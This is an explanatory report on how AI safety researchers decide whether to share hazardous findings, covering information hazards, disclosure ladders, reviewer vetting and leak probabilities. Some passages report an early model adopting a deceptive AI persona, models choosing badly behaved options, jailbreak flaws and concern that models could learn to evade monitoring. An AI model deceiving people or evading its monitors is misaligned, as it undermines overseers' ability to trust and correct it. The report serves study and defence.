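# Sharing sensitive AI safety findings with trusted reviewers: vetting, confidential channels and end-to-end encryption

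## Why researchers seek confidential review

Confidential review means privately showing an unpublished finding to a few chosen people and asking them to criticise it before its author decides what to do with it. Security researchers do something similar when they report a software flaw to the manufacturer before telling the public. AI safety is the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. Its researchers seek confidential review because some results that would help people make AI safer would also help others misuse it, or would help companies build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them.

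In this report, a sensitive finding is a result, idea, dataset or piece of code that might cause serious harm if widely released. A trusted reviewer is someone outside the project who sees such a finding in confidence and criticises it.

### Information hazards and exfohazards

The basic vocabulary comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk created when true information spreads, or might spread, and could either do harm itself or help somebody else to do it. He left out false information, though it can hurt people too. The definition is still very broad because harm to anybody counts, even if the world as a whole gains. For example, it covers the harm to a job applicant who loses out to a better-informed rival.

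Bostrom sorted these risks partly by the form in which the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and just learning that something works can prompt others to try it. An attention hazard can arise even from facts already published. Someone looking for a way to do damage has many options to search through, and an expert who publicly expresses concern about one of them shortens the search.

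How much an author can protect by leaving things out depends on the type of hazard. Deleting the numbers from a draft addresses a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard. With an attention hazard, a specialist reveals something just by asking.

On the web forums where much AI safety discussion takes place, people shortened the term to "infohazard", which picked up a second meaning, partly from fiction: knowledge that hurts whoever learns it. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don’t use ‘infohazard’ for collectively destructive info*, objected to using one word for both meanings. He imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the recipe would not hurt the average person, who might even profit from it, but society would much rather that nobody knew it than that everybody did. A spoiler for a novel, by contrast, harms only the reader who hears it. Yudkowsky wanted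 to keep "infohazard" for knowledge like the spoiler and, after another forum user suggested "outfohazard", settled on "exfohazard" for knowledge like the recipe. Ruthenis (2023), in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, defined exfohazardous information as information that is not dangerous for individuals to know but becomes dangerous if widely known. His chief example was insight into how to make AI more capable.

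Not everyone has adopted the word "exfohazard". One later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post had never seen it and noted that people in biodefence still use Bostrom's broad term, while another reviewer used the new word often. Some forum readers distrusted all such terms, because an organisation can call an embarrassing secret a hazard and make hiding it sound like a public service. Their worry is fair, and it is a good reason to ask anyone who calls information a hazard to explain who would be harmed and how.

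Confidential review is possible because nearly all the sensitive findings that AI safety researchers worry about are exfohazards, which don't harm the reviewer who reads them but could do harm if they spread further.

### Four kinds of sensitive finding

The most awkward kind of finding for safety researchers is an alignment idea that also speeds up capabilities. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, while capabilities research makes them more able. A technique that makes a model reliably follow instructions does both. The forum essay *Safety isn’t safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety and alignment "almost always" bring powerful AI closer, since companies can use an obedient model to ship products and write code faster. It also argues that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, speeds up developers' work by helping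 them understand what they are building. The "almost always" is based on the author's long observation of the field, not on a count.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it is to measure the effects of safety research, even afterwards. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI worked on it from 2017 as a first step towards controlling more advanced systems, and the company later used it in ChatGPT. Critics within the safety community hold that the method removed an obstacle to selling the technology and helped set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Its defenders reply that companies would eventually have developed it anyway, that simpler training worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT's impact came mostly from a chat format that anyone could use. The two camps disagreed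 even with the whole public history available, and an author predicting the effects before publication has less evidence to go on.

Another kind of sensitive finding is a flaw in a deployed model, such as a prompt that reliably bypasses a public chatbot's safeguards. A researcher can tell the developer, but a prompt that works on one developer's system often works on others, so announcing it early may expose products whose makers have not been told. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, found that researchers are unsure what to report, when, and to whom. According to the paper, many report nothing, and others tell only one developer.

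Tests for dangerous capabilities produce a third kind of sensitive finding. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that language models enabled people with limited training in bioscience to perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. The paper acknowledged that this result was an attention hazard because it publicized that a barrier had dropped. It left out operational detail, but argued that concealing the result would have hidden a fast-changing risk from those who have to govern it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has noted that reports on such tests can increase the risk the tests are meant to measure, but that other researchers cannot replicate or compare the work without them. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore recommends publishing high-level findings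 in most cases, but sharing detailed methods and fully specified threat models only within trusted networks.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who run or publish studies of AI assistance in weapons development risk unintentionally breaking national security laws or the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Many therefore use harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, which provide weaker evidence.

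The final category is a company's proprietary designs, such as the architecture of an unreleased model (the plan of its internal computation). Bostrom listed the loss of such knowledge to a rival as an intellectual property hazard. The loss harms the firm, but in AI the public may have a stake as well. In October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that staff at AI companies had discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the intermediate steps, which are one of the main things safety researchers monitor. Outsiders would need to know something about these designs to judge the danger, but designs are what companies guard most closely. Even Anthropic, which gives staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access close to an employee's, tells its own people not to share model architectures with them,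 on the grounds that these have a high risk of leaking.

### The dilemma of asking for criticism

Suppose an independent researcher with no employer or close contacts in the field is studying how models behave on inputs unlike anything in their training data. This case adapts a hypothetical from a 2022 forum post that proposed a private hub for such work. The researcher accidentally discovers a training trick that makes models learn general rules from their data far sooner than usual and do remarkably well on tests of whether they are helpful, honest and harmless. The trick seems good for safety, but it also lets a small model trained on a single workstation predict text better than a much larger commercial one, and any AI company could apply it within days.

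The trick may not work. The gain might come from a bug or from test questions that slipped into the training data, or it might vanish in larger models. The researcher could then spend a year guarding a mistake. Authors are poor judges of whether their own findings hold up, and the field's habits give them little help. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone; his confidence interval allows for up to 27.8 percent of such papers citing one of these checks. Still, outsiders could read and challenge those papers, which they cannot do with a finding kept secret.

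The trick may work but already be known. If the large companies already use it, one more person knowing adds little danger, but a leak could matter a great deal if nobody has it. The researcher cannot tell which is true from the published literature, because leading companies keep much of their training method secret. The people who could easily answer work for those companies. They owe their employers secrecy, and their colleagues would be the first to use a new trick.

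Competent people disagree about how dangerous the trick would be if it is both real and new. Ruthenis pointed out that alignment researchers hold many different views about how AI might go wrong, and that one person's view can look ridiculous to another. Someone who expects disaster from faster progress will want the trick kept secret, while someone who thinks today's models are dangerous mainly because they generalise badly may want every laboratory to have it.

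The researcher needs other people's help, but everyone consulted also learns about the finding. The details a reviewer needs to give useful criticism are largely the same ones that would make a leak harmful. To find a bug, a reviewer needs the code, or at least an exact description of the method. A vaguer account ("a change to training that speeds up generalisation") is safer to share but lets the reviewer check almost nothing, and it still reveals that such a change exists. That knowledge alone may be enough to prompt a capable reader to look for the change, a risk Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

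Disclosing a secret is also far easier than making disclosed information secret again, according to reading notes on information hazards from Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with humanity's long-term future. This favours caution when in doubt, but not unlimited silence, because the same notes also list costs of secrecy, including lost progress and ideas that stay bad because nobody criticises them. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is worth having. A researcher who hints on a public forum at a discovery too dangerous to describe attracts attention without getting any criticism of the idea.

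### The choices open to the researcher

Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information often outweigh its harms. For that reason, most safety research needs no special handling. For the minority of findings that, like the training trick, may be both powerful and new, the researcher has roughly five options.

- **Drop the work.** This is cheap, and some independent researchers have abandoned whole lines of inquiry to avoid the problem. It gives up whatever the trick would have done for safety, and it does not stop somebody else from finding it.
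- **Keep silent but carry on.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, made nondisclosure its default in 2018. An institute has colleagues who can argue over an idea indoors. A person working alone does not.
- **Consult a few people.** The finding spreads, but only to people the author has picked, and on terms that the author can set beforehand.
- **Tell a company or a government.** For a flaw in a deployed model this is often right, since the developer is the one who can fix it. The training trick is a different matter: a company that hears of it has every commercial reason to use it. A government agency has less of that motive, but the researcher may not know which office to approach or what it would do with the information.
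- **Publish.** Everyone can then check the result and build on it, including those whom the author feared. Authors can soften this by leaving out details, as the novice-uplift team did, but a training trick that fits in a paragraph has few details to remove.

The main argument for consulting a few people first is that it leaves the other options open. A researcher who does so can still publish, go to a company, or drop the matter, and will choose better for having heard their views. Publication rules out all the other options. A researcher can return to work that was dropped, but without any criticism has no new reason to do so.

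The idea also has support outside the forums. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) summarises a workshop whose participants favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Nonlinear's notes also list sharing with "a subset of people" as a possible response, either to get their opinion on wider release or to let them prepare defences. Neither source provides a researcher with trusted people to share with, and Corey Wood, who compiled the notes, added his own question beside that entry about how to decide whom to share with. Making that decision is the hard part for a researcher who knows nobody in the field.

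## Deciding whether a finding is sensitive

Before looking for reviewers, a researcher has to judge whether a finding is sensitive enough to need them. People in AI safety have proposed several tests, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. Conjecture, an AI safety company, told its staff to treat almost any hint about faster training as a hazard. Beren Millidge, who had worked there, later argued that secrecy needs strong evidence on four points.

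### Conjecture's presumptive hazards

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) was an early attempt to turn forum discussion of information hazards into rules for an organisation. It covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It explicitly excludes leaks that would only damage the company's reputation, which partly answers the complaint that organisations call information hazardous to hide embarrassments.

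The policy lists five things that staff should presume it is hazardous to reveal:

- code that trains neural networks faster;
- a new technique that trains them faster;
- a new, specific theory that leads to such techniques;
- the fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a technique from the published literature to train networks faster;
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in doing so.

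Conjecture thought the entries on code, techniques and theories were obvious. The entries on using a published technique, or just being interested in one, are easier to dispute, because anyone can already read about the technique. The company included them because revealing that use or interest draws attention to ideas that do harm on average, which is Bostrom's attention hazard. Machine learning researchers publish far more training tricks than anyone has time to try, and many of them fail outside the original experiments, so a competitor benefits from learning which one a capable team has picked.

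A serious drawback of the rule is that someone who follows it cannot ask a colleague at another organisation whether a published method works. That is an ordinary question, and asking it is often the quickest way to learn that a method doesn't work. The rule also makes more sense for a company whose choices competitors watch than for an independent researcher whose interests hardly anyone would notice. Conjecture acknowledged that its reviewers disagreed about parts of the policy, but did not specify which parts.

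Conjecture also gave its staff worked scenarios to help with new cases that the five examples don't settle. In one, an employee on a public project thinks of an experiment that might make AI systems more capable. Conjecture advises the employee to ask the project lead privately and to assume the idea is hazardous if nobody knows whether it is. In another, the employee thinks the chance of a capabilities boost is very small and expects the idea to help alignment. That employee may discuss it without treating it as secret, but anyone who doubts that the chance is so small should assume the idea is risky. Conjecture didn't define "very small" numerically. Because new research is usually uncertain, the advice will favour secrecy in most cases where people need it.

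### Millidge's four conditions

Millidge started out in favour of secrecy norms and turned against them after seeing how they worked in practice, mainly because secret ideas get no criticism. In 2023 he proposed that nobody should call an idea an infohazard without strong empirical evidence that all of the following hold:

1. The idea advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
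2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. The machine learning community does not already know about it.
4. It is purely a capabilities idea, with no implications for safety.

The requirement that the idea be new came from experience. Millidge had often heard people call an idea extremely dangerous. When they told him what it was, he found that it had been in the literature for years with mixed results. He also warned that because researchers rarely publish failures, a simple idea that seems untried may be one that several doctoral students tried and dropped.

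Two of the other requirements are harder to defend. Showing that a technique works at scale costs money that an independent researcher may not have, and running the experiments means doing the capabilities research they were worried about. Read literally, the requirement that an idea have no safety implications means that an alignment idea that also speeds up capabilities can never qualify for secrecy, however large the speed-up. Such ideas are the most awkward kind of sensitive finding. Millidge probably did not intend to go that far, because he also wrote that someone who had found a completely new way to make training 100 times faster should, in general, not share it.

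### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought the four conditions might have been an improvement in Millidge's own environment but objected to making them a general rule.

In his view, the decision is about what to say, to whom and in what setting, and the same idea can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Suppose today's methods need another breakthrough before they lead to AI powerful enough to transform society. Somebody has probably already proposed it and been ignored. An unknown person who names it changes very little, even if they are right. The effect could be different if a leading figure praised the idea in a conference keynote, or if someone published code that others could run immediately to get record results.

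Byrnes also rejected the requirement that an idea work at scale. He compared present AI systems to aeroplanes and a different, future kind of AI to a rocket that nobody has built. Early rockets would do worse than aeroplanes on every test, and for years they would not fly at all because they lacked necessities such as rocket fuel. Inventing the fuel would still be important progress. He thought theoretical neuroscientists working in obscurity might be doing the most hazardous AI research, because each piece of an explanation of the brain brings people closer to copying it, even if the piece does nothing impressive alone.

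The rocket comparison shows a real gap in Millidge's test, but accepting it also removes the only evidence that could show a researcher to be wrong. If an idea may be dangerous before it works, almost any idea may be, and the overclaiming Millidge complained about becomes hard to check. Byrnes acknowledged that his own approach depends heavily on the details of each case. A participant in *the problem with infohazards as a concept* (2023), a forum discussion of Millidge's essay, likewise held that infohazards exist but that people have to weigh the costs and benefits of secrecy case by case, which is generally very hard.

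Byrnes would also ask whether capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish the idea anyway before AI becomes transformative. If so, he thought it might make sense to withhold it and work on something else, even if safety research suffers somewhat. Waiting also works well if the idea turns out to be wrong.

Forecasting what others will discover is difficult, however. In the same forum discussion, participants disagreed about how soon someone else would have made Claude Shannon's 1940s discoveries in information theory, even with the historical record available. Some thought nobody else had been close to his central results. Others replied that very few people had yet encountered the problem he solved, and that someone would soon have worked out the practical methods without him.

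Another forum essay, *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, describes the problem as a tree of technologies in which each one opens the way to others. Nobody can see the whole tree, so researchers must rely on rules of thumb based on the information close at hand. They may also start a project believing it will be safe to publish, then change their minds as they learn where it leads. A judgement made at the start therefore needs another look before publication.

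### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Conjecture and Millidge were both concerned with faster AI progress. Their tests offer little help when the fear is deliberate misuse, as with a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards or a study of what AI can contribute to biological weapons. For those cases, it helps to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) did in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, whether a piece of published knowledge would be more useful to people trying to cause a given harm or to people trying to prevent it.

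How much a finding helps attackers depends on whether they would have learned it anyway and whether they can use it. Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Who falls into the zone depends on what the author releases. A new insight is most useful to strong teams that had nearly reached it. Code is most useful to weaker teams, since strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. A trained model helps people who could not afford the training. An author can therefore decide separately about each part of a finding.

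How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution would be to distribute. Publishing a software flaw tends to help them, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and computers install it automatically. Flaws in physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bomb shelter.

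Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software patch can change that. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls, and attackers can often train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They relied on argument and analogy and did not measure what happened after research was published. They also left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a finding may still be worth publishing even if doing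 so would reduce security.

For a flaw in a deployed model, a useful question is whether a superficial change would remove the weakness or whether it is built into the fundamentals of the system. If the developer can block a harmful prompt within weeks, it makes sense to follow the usual practice in software security of telling the developer first and publishing later. A method that exploits something common to all language models is harder to fix, and publishing it early would mostly help attackers.

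Shevlane and Dafoe also addressed the common argument that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They wanted authors to set this argument aside and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, researchers could each assume that somebody else was about to release a finding, and publish it even though most of the field would have preferred to keep it back. Byrnes did consider whether others were likely to publish, but treated this as a reason to wait.

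### Published research as training data

Since those tests appeared, some researchers have also begun to worry about how their papers could affect future language models. Companies train models on enormous amounts of web text, including AI safety research. Future models might learn from this research how developers test and monitor them, or might imitate the badly behaved AI systems it describes.

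Something like the second problem has already happened. According to passages the programmer Simon Willison quoted from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, an early version of the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own papers, probably because its training data included transcripts that Anthropic had published. Further training removed most of the behaviour. Willison also noted that Anthropic had begun adding canary strings to the transcripts it releases. These machine-readable markers let developers find a document and leave it out of future training data. They are only a partial remedy, because other people's summaries and discussions of a paper don't include them, and they work only if developers filter for them.

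Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models from scratch on different selections of text and then giving them thousands of scenarios, each with a well-behaved and a badly behaved option. On the main set of questions, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. The figure fell to 31 percent when the researchers removed most text about AI, and to 9 percent when they instead kept that text and added artificial documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1 percent of the data.

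These results are a weak argument for keeping safety research secret. The filter removed general discussion of AI and science fiction along with safety papers, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the papers. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the figure to 51 percent on questions that resembled those documents but made no difference on a separate set. After further training to turn the models into assistants, the model trained on the extra documents chose the bad option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The models were also far smaller than leading commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is a crude measure of behaviour.

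Tice and colleagues concluded that adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, but they still saw a case for filtering some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. An author can likewise discuss a safety problem openly while holding back the details that would help a model evade a particular safeguard.

### Navaie's disclosure ladder and review committee

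Navaie was more concerned with who makes the decision and how others can challenge it. His July 2026 proposal is part of a wider code of conduct for safety research in which open release is the default. He worried that if researchers could simply declare an exception for information hazards, they would use it to hide inconvenient evidence. Under his scheme, researchers would choose from four levels of disclosure.

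| Level | What the author releases |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, evaluation methods, overall results and a summary of uncertainties, with data where the law allows |
| L1: public with redactions | The same material without the prompts, model weights or attack details that would add to capabilities, and with a recorded reason for the omissions |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted people who will try to replicate or break the result under agreed terms |
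| L3: delayed release | For now, only the fact that the material exists and the reason for holding it back; the material itself once the risk has fallen or defences exist |

Any restriction would need approval from a committee of at least three: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team where the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but it would still have to name an external reviewer if the study claimed to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For claims used to justify releasing a model or to shape regulation, Navaie wanted a standing body with recorded minutes, like the ethics boards that oversee research on human subjects.

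The committee would fill in and sign a template with five parts:

- **Threat model:** who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
- **Expected harm:** how plausible the misuse is and how much damage it would do.
- **Mitigation:** whether redaction, combining data into totals or controlled access would reduce the risk.
- **Disclosure level:** which rung of the ladder applies.
- **Re-evaluation:** a date or condition for considering wider release.

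If any part is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction, so the people who want secrecy have to justify it. Conjecture did the opposite and accepted requests for secrecy by default.

A public log would then record the disclosure level, the re-evaluation date, the categories of material withheld and the names of the committee members who signed. Anyone could appeal on the grounds that the restriction was too broad or poorly supported, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction had continued past its re-evaluation date. A new committee would hear the appeal, and at least half its members would need to have had no part in the original decision.

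The ladder doesn't include complete silence, since even delayed release means announcing that something exists. The announcement does little harm when the withheld material is, say, an attack prompt, because everybody knows such prompts exist. It is riskier for a surprising discovery, because it may be enough to send others looking. Navaie believed a log could open a decision to scrutiny without defeating the restriction. That seems right if the log entry mentions only a broad category such as "training code", but doubtful if it describes what the code achieves.

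No one has yet shown that the procedure leads to better decisions, and Navaie called the code a proposal whose benefits remain unproven. His pilot study supports only the premise that outside checking is rare. The ten alignment papers he examined cited no independent verification, though nine discussed their own limitations in some substance. With so small a sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers with such verification extends up to 27.8 percent, by Wilson's formula. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two people coding each one, was still in progress.

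### Applying the tests to the training trick

The training trick from the earlier example seems to make a small model both far more capable and better behaved. Under Millidge's conditions, the researcher who found it has no good case for keeping it secret. The gain is far larger than a typical conference paper would report, but nobody has yet ruled out a mistake, tried the trick at scale or found out whether large companies already use it. Even if further work settled these doubts in favour of secrecy, the trick would still fail the condition that a finding have no implications for safety, because it seems to make models better behaved. The researcher's only other argument would be Millidge's separate remark about a hundredfold speed-up, and there is no evidence yet of a gain that large.

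A committee using Navaie's template might complete it as follows:

- **Threat model:** AI companies could use the trick within days to build more powerful systems, and small groups could train capable models on cheap hardware. None of them need intend any harm. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that their own framework could likewise extend to people who are careless or who put other goals ahead of safety.
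- **Expected harm:** none if the result is a mistake, and possibly severe if it is real and new. Members who disagree about the dangers of faster AI progress will give different estimates.
- **Mitigation:** redaction would not help much, because the whole method fits in a paragraph. Controlled access would work, since a few people can test the code without anyone publishing it.
- **Disclosure level:** L2, controlled access.
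- **Re-evaluation:** when an independent attempt at replication finishes or another team publishes the same method, and in any case after six months.

So Millidge's conditions point towards open discussion and Navaie's template towards a temporary restriction, mainly because they handle uncertainty differently. Millidge wanted strong evidence of danger before allowing secrecy, while Navaie would let a committee act on a plausible threat as long as it sets a time to reconsider. Open discussion will probably expose the trick sooner if it is a mistake, because more people will look, but nobody can take it back after publication if it is real and dangerous.

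For this finding, a short restriction looks like the better choice. A few competent people could probably find out within months whether the trick works. But Navaie's committee needs an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, and the researcher in the example knows neither.

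## How many people to tell

Navaie's committee has a minimum of three people, which may not be the right number. Each extra reviewer makes a mistaken decision less likely and a leak more likely. Simple probability gives rough estimates of both effects, and the best number depends heavily on how well the reviewers keep secrets.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five people know the training trick, either because each discovered it or because one told the rest. Any of them could publish it, and each would do so only if they thought the world would gain. The trick is still more likely to come out than it should be, because the most optimistic of the five effectively decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse and compared it to the winner's curse in auctions,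 where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

In their model, releasing a finding has a true value, which is negative if release does harm. Nobody knows the true value. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Take a true value of −1 and errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Someone will wrongly favour release only if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. Call that probability e. The chance that at least one of N people wrongly favours release is

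1 − (1 − e)^N

For five people this comes to 1 − 0.841^5, or about 58 percent. Four people are enough to bring it to about 50 percent.

The same people do much better if they vote. *When the crowd gets it wrong* sets out the formula behind Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result about majority decisions. It adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the voters reach a given verdict, assuming that they are equally competent and judge independently. The chance that at least three of five people wrongly favour release is

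10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

or about 3 percent. So five people with the same information and the same failings release a harmful finding 58 percent of the time if each acts alone, and 3 percent of the time if they follow the majority.

The curse also works in reverse when any member can block a release. Conjecture required everyone on a private project to agree before the company made any of it public, and also wanted a strong majority of trusted outsiders to agree. If five people each have a veto, a harmful finding almost never gets out. But if the finding is good, with a true value of +1, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of them will wrongly block it.

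### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues noted that people often still disagree after sharing all their evidence and talking it over, which is the most natural remedy. They also noted that when the dispute is about whether to disclose something, sharing it may itself do the harm.

Another remedy requires no communication. Each person can ask what they would believe if they turned out to be the most optimistic of the group, and require a higher estimated value before acting. If true values are themselves normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold rises from 0 for a person alone to 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of four people releases a finding worth −1 falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. The chance that a finding worth +1 is released also falls, from almost 100 percent to about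 94 percent. People rarely have such exact numbers, and Bostrom and colleagues doubted that many could do the calculation.

They also suggested that people keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. The group might follow an existing institution or hold a majority vote. Someone who cannot contact the others can imagine how they would vote. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when a large group of them agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

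Before reviewers see a finding, they should agree on how the group will decide whether to release it. Otherwise, each person the author consults is one more who might release it on their own.

The main objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raised the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. They replied that such successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a fair vote might have to include outsiders. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disagrees, arguing that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. It favors arguments about specific harms instead. One reader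 proposed a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", because a group learns little from members who have all adopted the same view.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the theory but thought society often manages the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later stages of testing should catch the dangers. He thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he placed future AI in all three groups. The training trick fits his description because, if its author posts it on a forum, a company can use it without any later stage of testing.

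### The arithmetic of leaks

Voting reduces errors, but every voter has to know the secret. If n people each keep it with probability p, and each person's behaviour is independent of the others', the chance of at least one leak is

1 − p^n

Conjecture used this formula to explain why it would not share secrets with its whole staff. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74 percent. It drops to 21 percent if each person's chance is 95 percent, and to 4 percent if it is 90 percent. Conjecture concluded that "trust does not scale". With only four reviewers, the chance that all of them keep every secret is about 96, 81 or 66 percent, respectively.

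Conjecture chose those levels as illustrations and did not measure them. In nine studies of secrets in ordinary life, the psychologists Jessica Salerno and Michael Slepian found that people had revealed 26 percent of the secrets that someone close had confided in them (ASU News, 2022). If each of four reviewers had a 26 percent chance of talking, the chance that at least one would talk would be 70 percent. The comparison is rough, because these were personal secrets, such as infidelity or unhappiness at work, and telling one friend counted as revealing them. Professional reviewers should do better, but an author needs a reason to assume 99 percent.

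Salerno and Slepian also found that people were more likely to reveal a secret if they thought the behaviour it concealed was immoral, apparently because they wanted to see the person punished. That could matter in AI safety, where some people think capabilities research is wrong. An otherwise discreet reviewer may feel justified in exposing an author who seems to be doing it.

### How the risk grows with time

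A reliability of 99 percent means little without a period attached. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, included time in a model meant to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come to light. If a is each member's yearly chance of leaking, N the number of members and t the number of years, his formula for the chance of exposure is

1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − a)^N])

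Grimes estimated the yearly chance that any one person would leak a secret from three real scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the leak rates from that. They ranged from about 4 in a million to about 250 in a million per person per year. At the lowest rate, around 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure, or 125 people could keep it for a century. At the highest rate, the chance that any of four reviewers would leak within ten years is still only about 1 percent.

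That figure may understate the risk. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that Grimes had only three cases, none of them a small group of 10 or 20, and had guessed how many people were involved. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, although perhaps only hundreds or tens knew of the programme. Overstating the size of the group makes each member seem less likely to leak. For the FBI case, Grimes used 500 people, but he also mentioned that 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. With 28 in place of 500, his method gives a yearly leak rate of about 0.4 percent per person. The chance that at least one of four reviewers leaks would then be about 2 percent within a year and 16 percent within ten.

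Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, made the same complaint about staff totals, but also argued that Grimes may have overestimated how often people leak, because he could study only secrets that had come out. Hagen also disputed the assumption that any leak exposes a secret. In 2006, for example, a technician named Mark Klein alleged that AT&T was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents years later. Doubt about the source would protect the training trick less, because a company that heard of it could test it.

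The published model also contained a mathematical error that made the chance of exposure fall as members died, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes acknowledged the mistake in *Correction* (2016) and replaced the formula for groups that change size with one that adds up the risk over time. His main conclusions had assumed a group of constant size, for which the formula above was correct. A commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* answered that if such a large error made no difference, he had not tested the model on a wide enough range of cases. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the corrected formula but kept the leak rate from his earlier paper, which was the weakest part of the model.

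The risk of a leak builds up over time, as in the model, even though we have no trustworthy leak rate. If each of four reviewers has a 95 percent chance of keeping the secret for a year, and the risk stays constant, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent over six months, 19 percent over a year and 87 percent over ten years. The six-month review date suggested for the training trick therefore limits the risk as well as the delay. Conjecture also observed that people find it harder to keep many secrets than one, so a reviewer who already holds several may be a worse choice than one who holds none.

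### A panel for the training trick

Suppose the true value of releasing the training trick is −1, so releasing it would do harm. The author alone would wrongly publish it 16 percent of the time. A majority vote of the author and four reviewers would reduce that to 3 percent, but sharing it with the reviewers would add a leak risk of 4 percent if each is 99 percent reliable, or 19 percent if each is 95 percent reliable. The table combines the two risks for panels of different sizes, assuming that the author never leaks.

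| People on the panel, including the author | Wrong vote to publish | Trick gets out, reviewers 99% reliable | Trick gets out, reviewers 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.9% | 21.1% |
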